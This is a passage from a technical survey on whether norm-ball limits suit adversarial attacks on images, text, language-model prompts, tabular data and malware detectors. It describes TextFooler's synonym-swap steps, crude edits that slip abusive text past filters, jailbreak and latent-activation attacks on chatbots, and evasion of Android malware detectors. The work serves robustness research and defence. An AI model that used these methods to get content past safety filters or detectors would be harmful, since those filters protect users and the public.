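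Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the attacked images into an online quiz so that others could repeat the test. Later evidence is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two pictures altered within 8/255 so that a robust model classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed them to a lecture audience with a short list of labels, most people agreed with the model. Fort helped design the defence under attack and chose the two examples, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

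### What attacks on robust models do to people

The early assumption that small changes never alter the label came from attacks on ordinary networks. These attacks mostly produce patterns that look like noise, whereas attacks on robust networks do not. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used both kinds of network to alter photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second to some of their 119 participants, who chose among nine kinds of animal.

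At an L2 budget of 30, changes computed on a robust network made people give a different label about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had little effect. Blending in a real photograph of the intended animal, up to the same L2 limit, also had little effect. Showing the pictures for as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the errors.

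These changes are far larger than the usual ImageNet benchmark allows. Its L-infinity ball of 4/255 limits the L2 length of a change to about 6, a fifth of the size Gaziv and colleagues used. Their study therefore doesn't show that labels change within that ball, but it helps explain how Bartoldson and colleagues could find deceptive images at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. As models become more robust, an attacker has to add more features of another object to fool them, and people see those features too. A benchmark that keeps the original labels may therefore become less accurate as models improve.

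Much smaller changes can also influence people without altering the label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and gave them unlimited time. In one experiment with 389 participants, an attack pushed one version toward one class, such as cat, and the other toward another, such as truck, though the photograph showed neither. Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

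Even at 2/255, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This preference was small but consistent, and it grew with the size of the allowed change. A neural network not used to make the changes chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name a single altered picture, however, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore found that small changes can sway a forced choice, which is a much weaker result than finding that the right answer has changed.

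*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that robust models do not categorize objects as people do, so a robust model is not a reliable substitute for human raters. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only one of two disagreeing models can match a person's answer, so the average had to be 50%.

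Seventeen other robust models that played no part in making the pictures give a fairer comparison. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people's answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. So a change that alters a robust model's answer won't reliably alter a person's. The pictures had no norm limit, though, so the study doesn't measure how often labels change inside a norm ball.

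### Removing images or adjusting the budget

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which makes a model's remaining errors more meaningful. But the attack produces different images for each model, so people would have to judge a new set every time. Raters also see only the images that the model got wrong, so removing some can raise its score but never lower it. A model that ignores real changes to the object would still get full credit.

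*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes an unchanged true label part of the definition of an adversarial change. This is the right rule in principle, but a computer can't check it without already knowing the true label of the altered image. A benchmark could instead score the model against the labels people give the altered images. On Bartoldson and colleagues' images, counting the deceptive ones as correct and dropping the ambiguous ones would give the model a score of about 80%. This method would still not penalise the model for keeping its answer when people changed theirs, unless someone also searched for such cases.

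A smaller budget would produce fewer invalid images, and some researchers already adjust it by dataset. *SORA* (2026) uses 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing their true labels, and 8/255 for its other datasets. But images within a dataset also differ in how much they can change before their label does. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change with an L2 norm of 1.12, and a horse that is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2. Both changes are more than twice the usual L2 budget, but a budget small enough for the ship would be needlessly small for the horse.

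Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image to keep changes imperceptible. The same method could keep the correct label unchanged if each image's budget were below ε\*(x). The model would then never have to give a wrong answer to count as robust, though it could still fail on harmless changes outside the ball.

ε\*(x) is hard to measure. Testing each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images at five perturbation sizes, with three people per image, would take 150,000 judgements, nearly ten times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' raters made. It would also require attacks designed to change what people see, probably computed on robust networks. The result would still be only an upper bound on ε\*(x), because a better attack might find a smaller change that alters the label.

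## Can a norm ball describe small changes to text?

PGD assumes that a pixel value can change by any small amount, and that a picture looks the same if every pixel changes little enough. Neither assumption holds for text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between one token and another, and readers can see the edits. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, though a few characters with different computer codes do look alike. Researchers therefore had to find substitutes for the norm ball, and some doubt that any such limit makes sense for chatbots.

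### One edit can reverse a sentence

The simplest way to represent a word as a vector is to use one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the entry for the word being represented and a 0 in all the others. Any two different words are then √2 apart in L2 distance, so "good" is as far from "great" as from "bad".

Edit distance is more informative. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, counted here in whole words.

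| Version | Word edits | Opinion of the film |
|---|---|---|
| I would recommend this film to anyone. | 0 | positive |
| I would recommend this movie to anyone. | 1 | positive |
| I would not recommend this film to anyone. | 1 | negative |
| Everyone should go and see it. | 7 | positive |

The second and third versions are equally close to the original but express opposite opinions. For this sentence, ε\*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the right label, is one edit. No change can be smaller than one edit, so only a budget of zero guarantees that the right label stays the same. The last version keeps the opinion but shares no words with the original. A budget of seven edits would allow it, but would also allow every other sentence of up to seven words, on any subject.

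A model can therefore fail by changing its answer when an edit keeps the meaning, or by keeping its answer when an edit flips the meaning. Most attacks look for the first kind of failure. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) looks for the second, which is the text version of invariance adversarial examples.

Discrete words also make the search harder. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word of a 20-word review and about 170 billion ways to replace two. The attacker can use a gradient to guess which replacements might work, but can't follow it in small steps as PGD does.

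### A ball around word embeddings

A language network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. These numbers can change by any amount, so embeddings can have a norm ball. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined the embeddings of a whole text into one long vector s and trained on

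s − ε · g/‖g‖₂,

where g is the gradient, with respect to s, of the log-probability of the correct label. This is a single L2 step of the full length ε. They first rescaled the embeddings to a standard spread, because the network could otherwise have made any change of size ε insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

The training improved accuracy on ordinary text. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant that penalises any change in the output, whatever the correct label, could also learn from unlabelled reviews and reached 5.91%. Replacing the adversarial changes with random noise gave error rates of 7.20% and 6.78% respectively, so the direction of the change mattered.

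Miyato and colleagues did not offer the method as a defence, because the altered embeddings don't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. Judging by their figures, the ball probably contains few real texts, if any, besides the original. Each embedding on IMDB has 256 numbers with a spread of about 1, so its typical length is √256, or 16. Before adversarial training, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) was 0.361. If both have the typical length, they are about 16 × √(2 × 0.361), or 13.6, apart. A radius of 5 for the whole text worked very well in training, so swapping "good" for "bad" would take a review far outside the ball.

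A larger ball would contain more real texts, but some of them would differ in meaning from the original. Before adversarial training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", ahead of "excellent", because a language model gives similar embeddings to words that fit the same places in a sentence. Adversarial training pushed "bad" down to 19th or 21st place, depending on the variant. A ball of any size also excludes a sentence made by adding "not" to the original, because the extra word adds dimensions to the vector and the L2 distance between vectors of different dimensions is undefined.

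### Synonym swaps and edit limits

Other attacks search through real texts and limit how far each may differ from the original. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), earlier attacks limited the visible change, such as the number of edited words, while later ones try to measure the change in meaning. Both limits substitute for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every candidate. Morris and colleagues still consider edit distance useful when an attacker is willing to misspell words, and when a defender wants to prove that no text within a given distance changes the model's answer.

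*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of the later kind. The attack needs only the model's outputs and confidence scores.

1. Delete each word in turn to see how much the model's answer depends on it, and start with the most important word. Skip words such as "the" and "when".
2. List up to 50 possible synonyms, whose embeddings must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. These embeddings come from a method that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.
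3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. Discard those that make the sentence too different, as measured by a second neural network that turns whole sentences into vectors.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise use the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

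TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB by changing 6.1% of the words. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words.

The similarity check is a weak substitute for a ball. The printed algorithm compares each new version of the sentence with the previous one, although the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original. If the program follows the printed algorithm, the sentence can drift further from the original with every swap. PGD prevents this drift by projecting back into the ball. The similarity measure can also be wrong, as LPIPS can for images. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that an apparent adversarial example may result from a failure of the constraint, in which case the classifier may not have made a mistake.

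### Does the meaning survive?

Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mixture of original and altered sentences, with two judges for each task. The labels for the original and altered versions matched for 92% of MR film reviews and 85% of examples from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Small changes in meaning matter more in SNLI. A report that a kid is running implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", while the same swap would rarely change whether a film review seems positive or negative.

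Morris and colleagues thought that earlier studies had asked the wrong question, because readers may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. The researchers instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 or more counting as success. TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, scored 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

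They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, based on human ratings, and added a grammar checker. (They give the earlier word threshold as 0.5, where Jin and colleagues give 0.7.)

| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
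| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models of the time were fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The drop probably overstates how many of the original attacks were invalid, because strict thresholds also exclude some good synonyms. Most of the drop came from the limit on individual words, without which the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of examples from these three datasets.

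Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 people and nine word-swap attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each person read five altered and five unaltered texts of up to 50 words, one at a time. No one saw both versions of a text in this part of the study. Participants labelled each text and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

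People gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The study's headline figure is that people would put 28% of altered texts in a different class, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. People judged that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones, so they were right about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues found almost the same rate, 69.2%, for TextFooler.

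People correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly lower than their accuracy on the originals. They correctly labelled only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, where guessing would give 50%. BAE and CLARE use a language model to propose words that fit the context. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same context, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

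Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label. A smaller limit on the number of changed words might therefore make edits harder to notice without making people more likely to label the text correctly. The study tested only for a linear relationship and only on reviews, where a single word can determine the opinion expressed.

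TextFooler preserved labels well in this study, but Morris and colleagues found that readers were unsure whether it preserved meaning. These findings are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive. Labels change more often in tasks that depend on exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The majority vote of three readers was right for only 71.5% of the altered pairs, mostly because of bad synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

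Newer attacks have not solved the problem. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to judge five attacks that see only the target model's final answer. GPT-4o rated between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered MR reviews as consistent with the originals, depending on the attack, and the paper's own attack scored only slightly higher than the rest. This is weaker evidence than a human study, since GPT-4o mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered reviews.

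### Should text attacks be hard to notice?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) see no reason why an attacker should hide the edits. They consider someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter. The message has to remain abusive to its readers, but it doesn't matter if they notice strange spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries ahead of small changes and fluent writing. Gilmer and colleagues took the same view of attackers in general.

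They tested the idea on classifiers for hate speech, spam, fake reviews and other security tasks, and let the attacker see only the final decision. Their own attack makes crude edits, such as misspellings and irrelevant additions, that require no knowledge of language models. On one hate-speech dataset, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with an average of 78. Human raters scored how well the altered messages kept their abusive meaning, up to a maximum of 2, and gave the crude attack 1.98 and TextFooler 0.87. The more visible edits therefore preserved the message better, whereas a distance limit is based on the assumption that smaller changes do.

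Crude edits don't work everywhere. On the two spam datasets, no attack in the study succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. But crude edits can still affect larger models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge long answers to questions and found that misspellings lowered GPT-4o's performance by 9% to 10%, more than synonym swaps did.

Chen and colleagues accept that the quality of the writing matters for some attacks, since spam and fake news work better if they read naturally. They also accept that keeping changes small is important when researchers use adversarial examples as extra training data. The examples keep their original labels, so a change in meaning would train the model on a wrong label.

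Morris and colleagues say a limit is also needed to compare attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than earlier work had for GeneticAttack, which made TextFooler's search look better. Morris and colleagues then ran both searches on MR under the same constraints. Under TextFooler's own constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of examples and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher reported rate had come from looser constraints. Its search does need far fewer queries than GeneticAttack's.

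This is a good argument for fixing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules should require small changes. Researchers could compare attacks just as fairly by allowing any edit, fixing the number of queries, and counting only messages that readers still understand as intended. The drawback is that people have to judge the results, whereas a computer can check an edit distance immediately.

### Prompts with no original to stay near

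A chatbot's developers usually want to prevent harmful outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon. Rando and colleagues argue that this goal removes the reason for having a norm ball. The usual requirement for an image classifier F is

F(x + δ) = y(x) for every original x and every δ in S,

where y(x) is the right label for x. The requirement for a chatbot M is

M(p) is not in H, for every prompt p,

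where H is the set of harmful outputs.

The right answer in the first requirement depends on the original image. If the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, a classifier that answered "dog" would be right, and the attack wouldn't reveal a weakness. The norm ball excludes most such replacements. The second requirement doesn't depend on an original input. If an output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, producing it is a failure even when the attacker has written an entirely new prompt, so a limit on distance would only exclude real failures.

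Without a limit, researchers lose much of what made the image problem manageable. There is no finite set of prompts to search, and gradients are a poor guide for changing discrete text. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find the worst prompts more reliably than automated attacks. H has no formal definition either, so researchers often ask another language model to decide what counts as harmful. Some apparent successes are trivial, as when the user supplies the harmful text and the model repeats it.

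Rando and colleagues argue that the requirement that a model never reveal harmful knowledge is hard to define or test, because the same knowledge can take many forms. They are responding to the view that a rule without exceptions should be easier to enforce. On that view, a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to use the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

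Developers also want more than the rule against harmful output, because a model that refused every request would satisfy it. A useful model has to answer harmless requests, and the right answer to these again depends on the prompt. A single word may separate a harmless request from a harmful one, just as "not" reverses a review. The argument also doesn't apply to language models that filter spam or grade essays, since each input still has a right answer.

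Researchers could restore a limit artificially, for example by allowing only a fixed number of edits to a given request. Rando and colleagues suggest this as a toy problem, and say the field has largely avoided it and studied attackers with no limits instead. Such a limit would make results comparable, but a model that resisted every allowed edit might still fail on a completely different prompt.

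### Norm balls inside a language model

One type of defence applies the norm ball to the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of to the prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a language model into f, which turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and g, which turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. PGD then searches for a change δ to the activations, within an L2 budget, that makes the model misbehave, and training adjusts the model to behave well despite the change.

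*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the details of one version. Each training example has a prompt x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The objective is

min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0.

L is high when a reply is improbable, so the attacker makes the harmful reply more probable relative to the harmless one, and the trainer does the reverse. The attack takes 16 PGD steps and changes activations at the embeddings and three later layers.

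This supplies the original, the right answer and the fixed budget that the prompt problem lacks, and gradients work within that budget. Researchers can compare two models under the same budget and look for hidden weaknesses without first finding a prompt that triggers them. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that even random changes to hidden activations could expose weaknesses in safety training, and proposed training on similar random changes to fix them. Resistance to random changes is a weaker result than resistance to PGD, which searches for the worst direction.

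Training on activations is meant to protect against prompts that nobody has thought of, too. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so changes made at this level may last longer. But a test inside the ball can't confirm that protection, because we don't know whether any prompt produces the activations tested, or whether the activations from a new prompt would fall inside the ball.

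An attacker could submit any image that PGD finds inside the ball, but there may be no prompt that produces the activations it finds, so a failure on those activations may never occur in use. An attacker might also find a prompt that makes the model fail and whose activations lie far outside the ball. If this prompt has more tokens than the original, the L2 distance between their activations is undefined because the two tables of numbers differ in size, as happened with embeddings when "not" was added. Resistance to changes inside the ball is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to prompts.

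*MixAT* (2025) illustrates the second problem with a ball around the prompt's embeddings. It reports that training within this ball protects a model well against continuous changes but not against reworded harmful requests. It therefore rephrases the request before centring the ball on the new version. This covers more of the prompts that people might write, but the coverage now depends on the choice of rephrasings as well as the radius.

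The radius is hard to interpret. Nobody perceives activations, so a radius of 6.0 can't stand for a change that people would overlook. Its effect also depends on how large the activations are, and a model could in principle make the same radius less demanding by enlarging them. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings because of this problem. If the radius is too large, the ball around the activations for a harmful request could include those for a harmless one, just as a ball around an image of one digit can include an image of another. Training would then teach the model to refuse both requests.

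Rando and colleagues say that no current defence for language models, including this kind of training, produces a system whose security anyone can formally analyse or quantify. The evidence has to come from tests on actual prompts, including ones written by people who know about the defence. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computing resources needed for the training and reports a better balance between robustness and resource use, but it tested only language models used as classifiers and leaves open-ended replies to future work. Classification is the easier case for a norm ball because every input has a correct label that we might reasonably expect a small change to preserve.

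## Can a norm ball describe changes to tables, malware and network traffic?

A fraud detector takes a row of a table as input, and a malware detector takes a list of facts about a program. Both inputs are represented as numbers, so PGD can run on them much as it does on images. But although any combination of pixel values makes an image, many combinations of these other numbers don't describe a loan, program or network connection that could exist.

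### Records that cannot exist

Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debt and debt-to-income ratio as inputs. In raw numbers, a change of 1,500 in debt is 50,000 times as large as a change of 0.03 in the ratio, so researchers rescale the features before measuring distance. In this example, the bank divides income by 200,000 and debt by 100,000, leaves the ratio as it is, and sets an L-infinity budget of 0.03.

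| Record | Income | Debt | Ratio | Largest rescaled change | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0 | yes |
| Only the ratio moves | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.43 | 0.03 | no |
| Debt rises and the ratio follows | 50,000 | 21,500 | 0.43 | 0.03 | yes |
| Income falls and the ratio follows | 46,512 | 20,000 | 0.43 | 0.03 | yes |

All four records lie in the ball, but the second is inconsistent because its ratio should be 20,000 divided by 50,000, or 0.40. PGD changes each feature separately, so the ratio may not match the other two features. If the model errs only on the second record, no applicant can trigger the error, but it still lowers robust accuracy.

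If the bank divides the number of children by 10, one more child is a change of 0.1, which is outside the ball, so the ball allows only fractional changes to the number of children. An applicant can't change their date of birth. Marital status usually takes up one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, so the ball contains invalid entries such as 0.97 for married and 0.03 for divorced.

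It is also unclear what the ball would represent. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a fraud detector that reads the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. They ask whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. The question has no good answer, because anyone can read the amount and the device exactly. A small ball would also exclude raising the amount to $2,000, which might gain a fraudster far more.

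The argument for the norm ball as a first requirement is much weaker for tables, malware and network traffic, because attackers may be unable to produce the inputs on which the model fails.

### Changing the shape of the ball

The mildest repair keeps the ball and stretches it. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit on δ with

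‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix that makes some changes count for more than others. In the simplest version, Ω gives each feature its own weight. The version that did best overall uses Σ, the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together:

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ε.

Statisticians call the left-hand side the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two features, such as the packets and bytes a computer sends, each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 is a change of L2 length 1.41, and so is raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second, so a budget of 2 allows only the first, which fits the correlation in the data.

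Erdemir and colleagues ran PGD training with both kinds of ball, sized so that the average L2 size of the changes was about the same. They usually got the best results by computing Σ from harmless examples only, which stretches the ball along the directions in which those examples differ. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each model still detected.

| Task and attack | Ordinary L2 ball | Ball weighted by covariance |
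|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, altered files | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Twitter spam, FGSM with ε = 1 | 62.4% | 91.0% |
| Twitter spam, Carlini–Wagner attack | 59.7% | 73.0% |
| Twitter spam, DeepFool | 64.5% | 98.4% |

The spam figures are for the largest training budget, 1.5. At a budget of 1, the gaps for FGSM and DeepFool were larger (47 and 36 points), but at budgets of 0.5 or less none of the three gaps exceeded 15 points. Weighted balls also did better on Windows malware and on German credit records, though the credit test used only 155 altered records. On the PDF files, a model without adversarial training caught 11.1%, so the ordinary ball accounted for most of the improvement and the new shape added 5.5 points.

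Stretching the ball to reflect correlations makes an inconsistent ratio use up more of the perturbation budget, but it doesn't enforce rules, so some inconsistent records remain inside. Erdemir and colleagues also treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped the credit features whose categories have no natural order.

Their proofs of robustness also need careful reading. For one spam model, they could prove that no change within the ordinary ball would alter the model's answer for 34.7% of spammers. With the weighted ball, the figure was 80.2%. The model was the same, so the higher figure reflects a set of changes that was easier to certify.

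### Adding rules

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto and colleagues keep the distance limit and add the rules that a valid record must obey. They write each rule as a function that measures how badly a record breaks it, then try to fool the model while keeping the violations small. The full method runs a fast gradient attack, then a more elaborate one, and finally a slower search.

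The attack also repairs records directly. It rounds whole-number features back toward their original values, so a count raised from 3 loans to 3.7 returns to 3 and can't exceed the limit. It also recomputes any feature that a formula determines. In the loan example, after raising the debt to 21,500, the attack sets the ratio to 0.43.

Someone has to write down the rules first, and any rule they omit goes unenforced. The distance limit still needs a justification too. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a later version of the work, argues that subtlety matters where staff check records by hand, and cites research with a major bank. It found several proposed measures of how noticeable a change to a record is, but nobody had compared them or tested them on people, so it used L2, the most established option.

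### Limits set by money

Kireev and colleagues drop similarity altogether and limit what the attacker can spend. Their attacker may make any feasible change for which

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning x into x′, in dollars for example. Early research on adversarial machine learning used costs in this way, but the field largely turned to norms after the discovery of adversarial examples for image networks. A cost can cover categories as well as numbers, and it can add up over features. Unlike a norm, it can also differ by direction, so that raising a value is cheap and lowering it is expensive.

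A single budget still treats all attacks as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore add the gain g, and assume that an attacker goes ahead only if

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit worth having. Suppose that disguising the device costs a fraudster $150 and τ is $100. A fraudulent payment of $200 would leave a profit of $50, which isn't enough, while one of $2,000 would leave $1,850. The attacker is in effect willing to spend up to $100 on the first payment and up to $1,900 on the second.

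In tests on three datasets, Kireev and colleagues found that training with the same cost budget for every example can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit. Training that took the attacker's gains into account worked well against both these attackers and those limited by a fixed budget.

They also don't require the true label to stay the same. They count any feasible change within the attacker's means as a threat if it achieves the attacker's goal. That suits fraud, where the payment stays fraudulent whatever the amount. It suits lending less well, because an applicant who really pays off a debt becomes less risky to lend to, and the model may be right to change its answer.

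The defender only needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A model that withstands every change an attacker could buy for $500 at the estimated costs also withstands an attacker with the same budget whose actual costs are higher. An estimate that is too high gives false reassurance, just as a norm ball does when it leaves out changes that attackers can easily make.

### Measures that stand in for visibility

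Some researchers still want altered records to be hard to notice. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on 11 datasets and four kinds of model, and scored the altered records on four measures, with lower scores being better on each.

- Proximity is the L2 distance between the altered record and the original.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered records that count as outliers, judged by Mahalanobis distance.
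- Sensitivity divides each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change to a feature that rarely varies counts for more.

Three of the attacks (FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start) limit the L-infinity size of the change. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for a change with a small L2 length. The L-infinity attacks generally fooled the models more reliably, but they changed nearly every numerical feature and moved records further from the originals. They also produced many more outliers, as the table shows for the three datasets that mix numbers and categories.

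| Dataset | L-infinity attacks | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity (market data) | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

He and colleagues conclude that DeepFool best balances success and subtlety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are designed to find the smallest change that works, while the others work within a fixed limit on its size. A failed attack that leaves the record unchanged also gets a perfect score for subtlety, and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed no features in some of the tests.

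The budgets are also uncertain. The benchmark gives 0.3 as the standard L-infinity budget for these comparisons, or 30% of each feature's range. On a dataset with five features, that budget limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. The reported distance for PGD reaches 1.27, so at least some runs must have used a larger budget.

He and colleagues combine the four measures with a harmonic mean so that a poor result on one would show in the total. But a harmonic mean is pulled toward its lowest values, and here low values are good. If three measures were 0.69 and the fourth were 0.01, their harmonic mean would be about 0.04, so one excellent result can hide three bad ones. The separate measures are more informative, but He and colleagues didn't check any of them against the judgement of people who review such records.

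### From features to working programs

A malware detector usually works on a list of numbers that software extracts from a program. These numbers, called features, record things such as which permissions an app requests or how often each byte value occurs in a file. The programs make up the problem space, and the lists of numbers make up the feature space. Computing a program's features is easy, but there is generally no way to turn a list of numbers back into a program.

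Pierazzi and colleagues formalised attacks in the problem space in 2020, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, expanded the work. They set four conditions for a realistic attack.

- The attacker must have transformations available that make the change, such as adding material to a program.
- The altered program must still do what the original did.
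- The program must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- Automatic preprocessing, such as removing code that never runs, must not undo the change.

None of these conditions involves distance. An attacker may be able to add a lot of harmless material to a program without changing what it does, but one small deletion can stop it working. *DMLDroid* (2025) contrasts this with images, where changing a pixel doesn't destroy the object. It checks that altered Android apps still work by running the original and altered versions in an emulator and comparing the logs.

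A norm also gives the same size to adding a permission and removing one, though the two changes can affect an app differently. Erdemir and colleagues say that an attacker can't change an Android app's permissions because the malicious function depends on them, while *DMLDroid* says that permissions can change without affecting the malicious behaviour. Both may be right, because an app can request a permission it never uses but can't work without one it needs.

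#### Why the best point may match no program

Many Android detectors use features that are 1 if an app contains some component and 0 if it doesn't. An L-infinity ball with a radius below 1 around an app's feature list contains no other valid feature list, because adding or removing a component changes its feature by 1.

Even an attack that switches whole features on and off may find a point that no program matches. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app as malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0 and lacks a component with a weight of −1.5. Switching that component on in feature space lowers the score to −0.5, so the attack succeeds. But in a working app, the component may need two others, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Adding all three gives a score of 0.2, and the detector still flags the app.

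Cortellazzi and colleagues call such extra changes side-effect features. If the original has features x and the best attack in feature space adds δ*, the altered program has features

x + δ* + η,

where η stands for the side effects. They compare this to the projection step in PGD. But the set of working programs has no formula, so an attacker generally can't compute η in advance and has to build programs and test them. The side effects may push the score either way.

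They prove that an attack with a working program can exist only if some list of features fools the model while obeying every feature rule that real programs obey. As the example shows, such a list doesn't guarantee that an attack exists. It does if the attacker can produce every such list, which is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

A proof that no valid list of features fools the model would therefore protect against every working program. A proof for a norm ball covers only the valid lists inside the ball, and attackers can use ones outside it. Using a dataset of about 150,000 Android apps, the researchers evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features. This evidently wasn't enough when an automatic method could make the changes in a few minutes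 per app.

#### Are all four conditions necessary?

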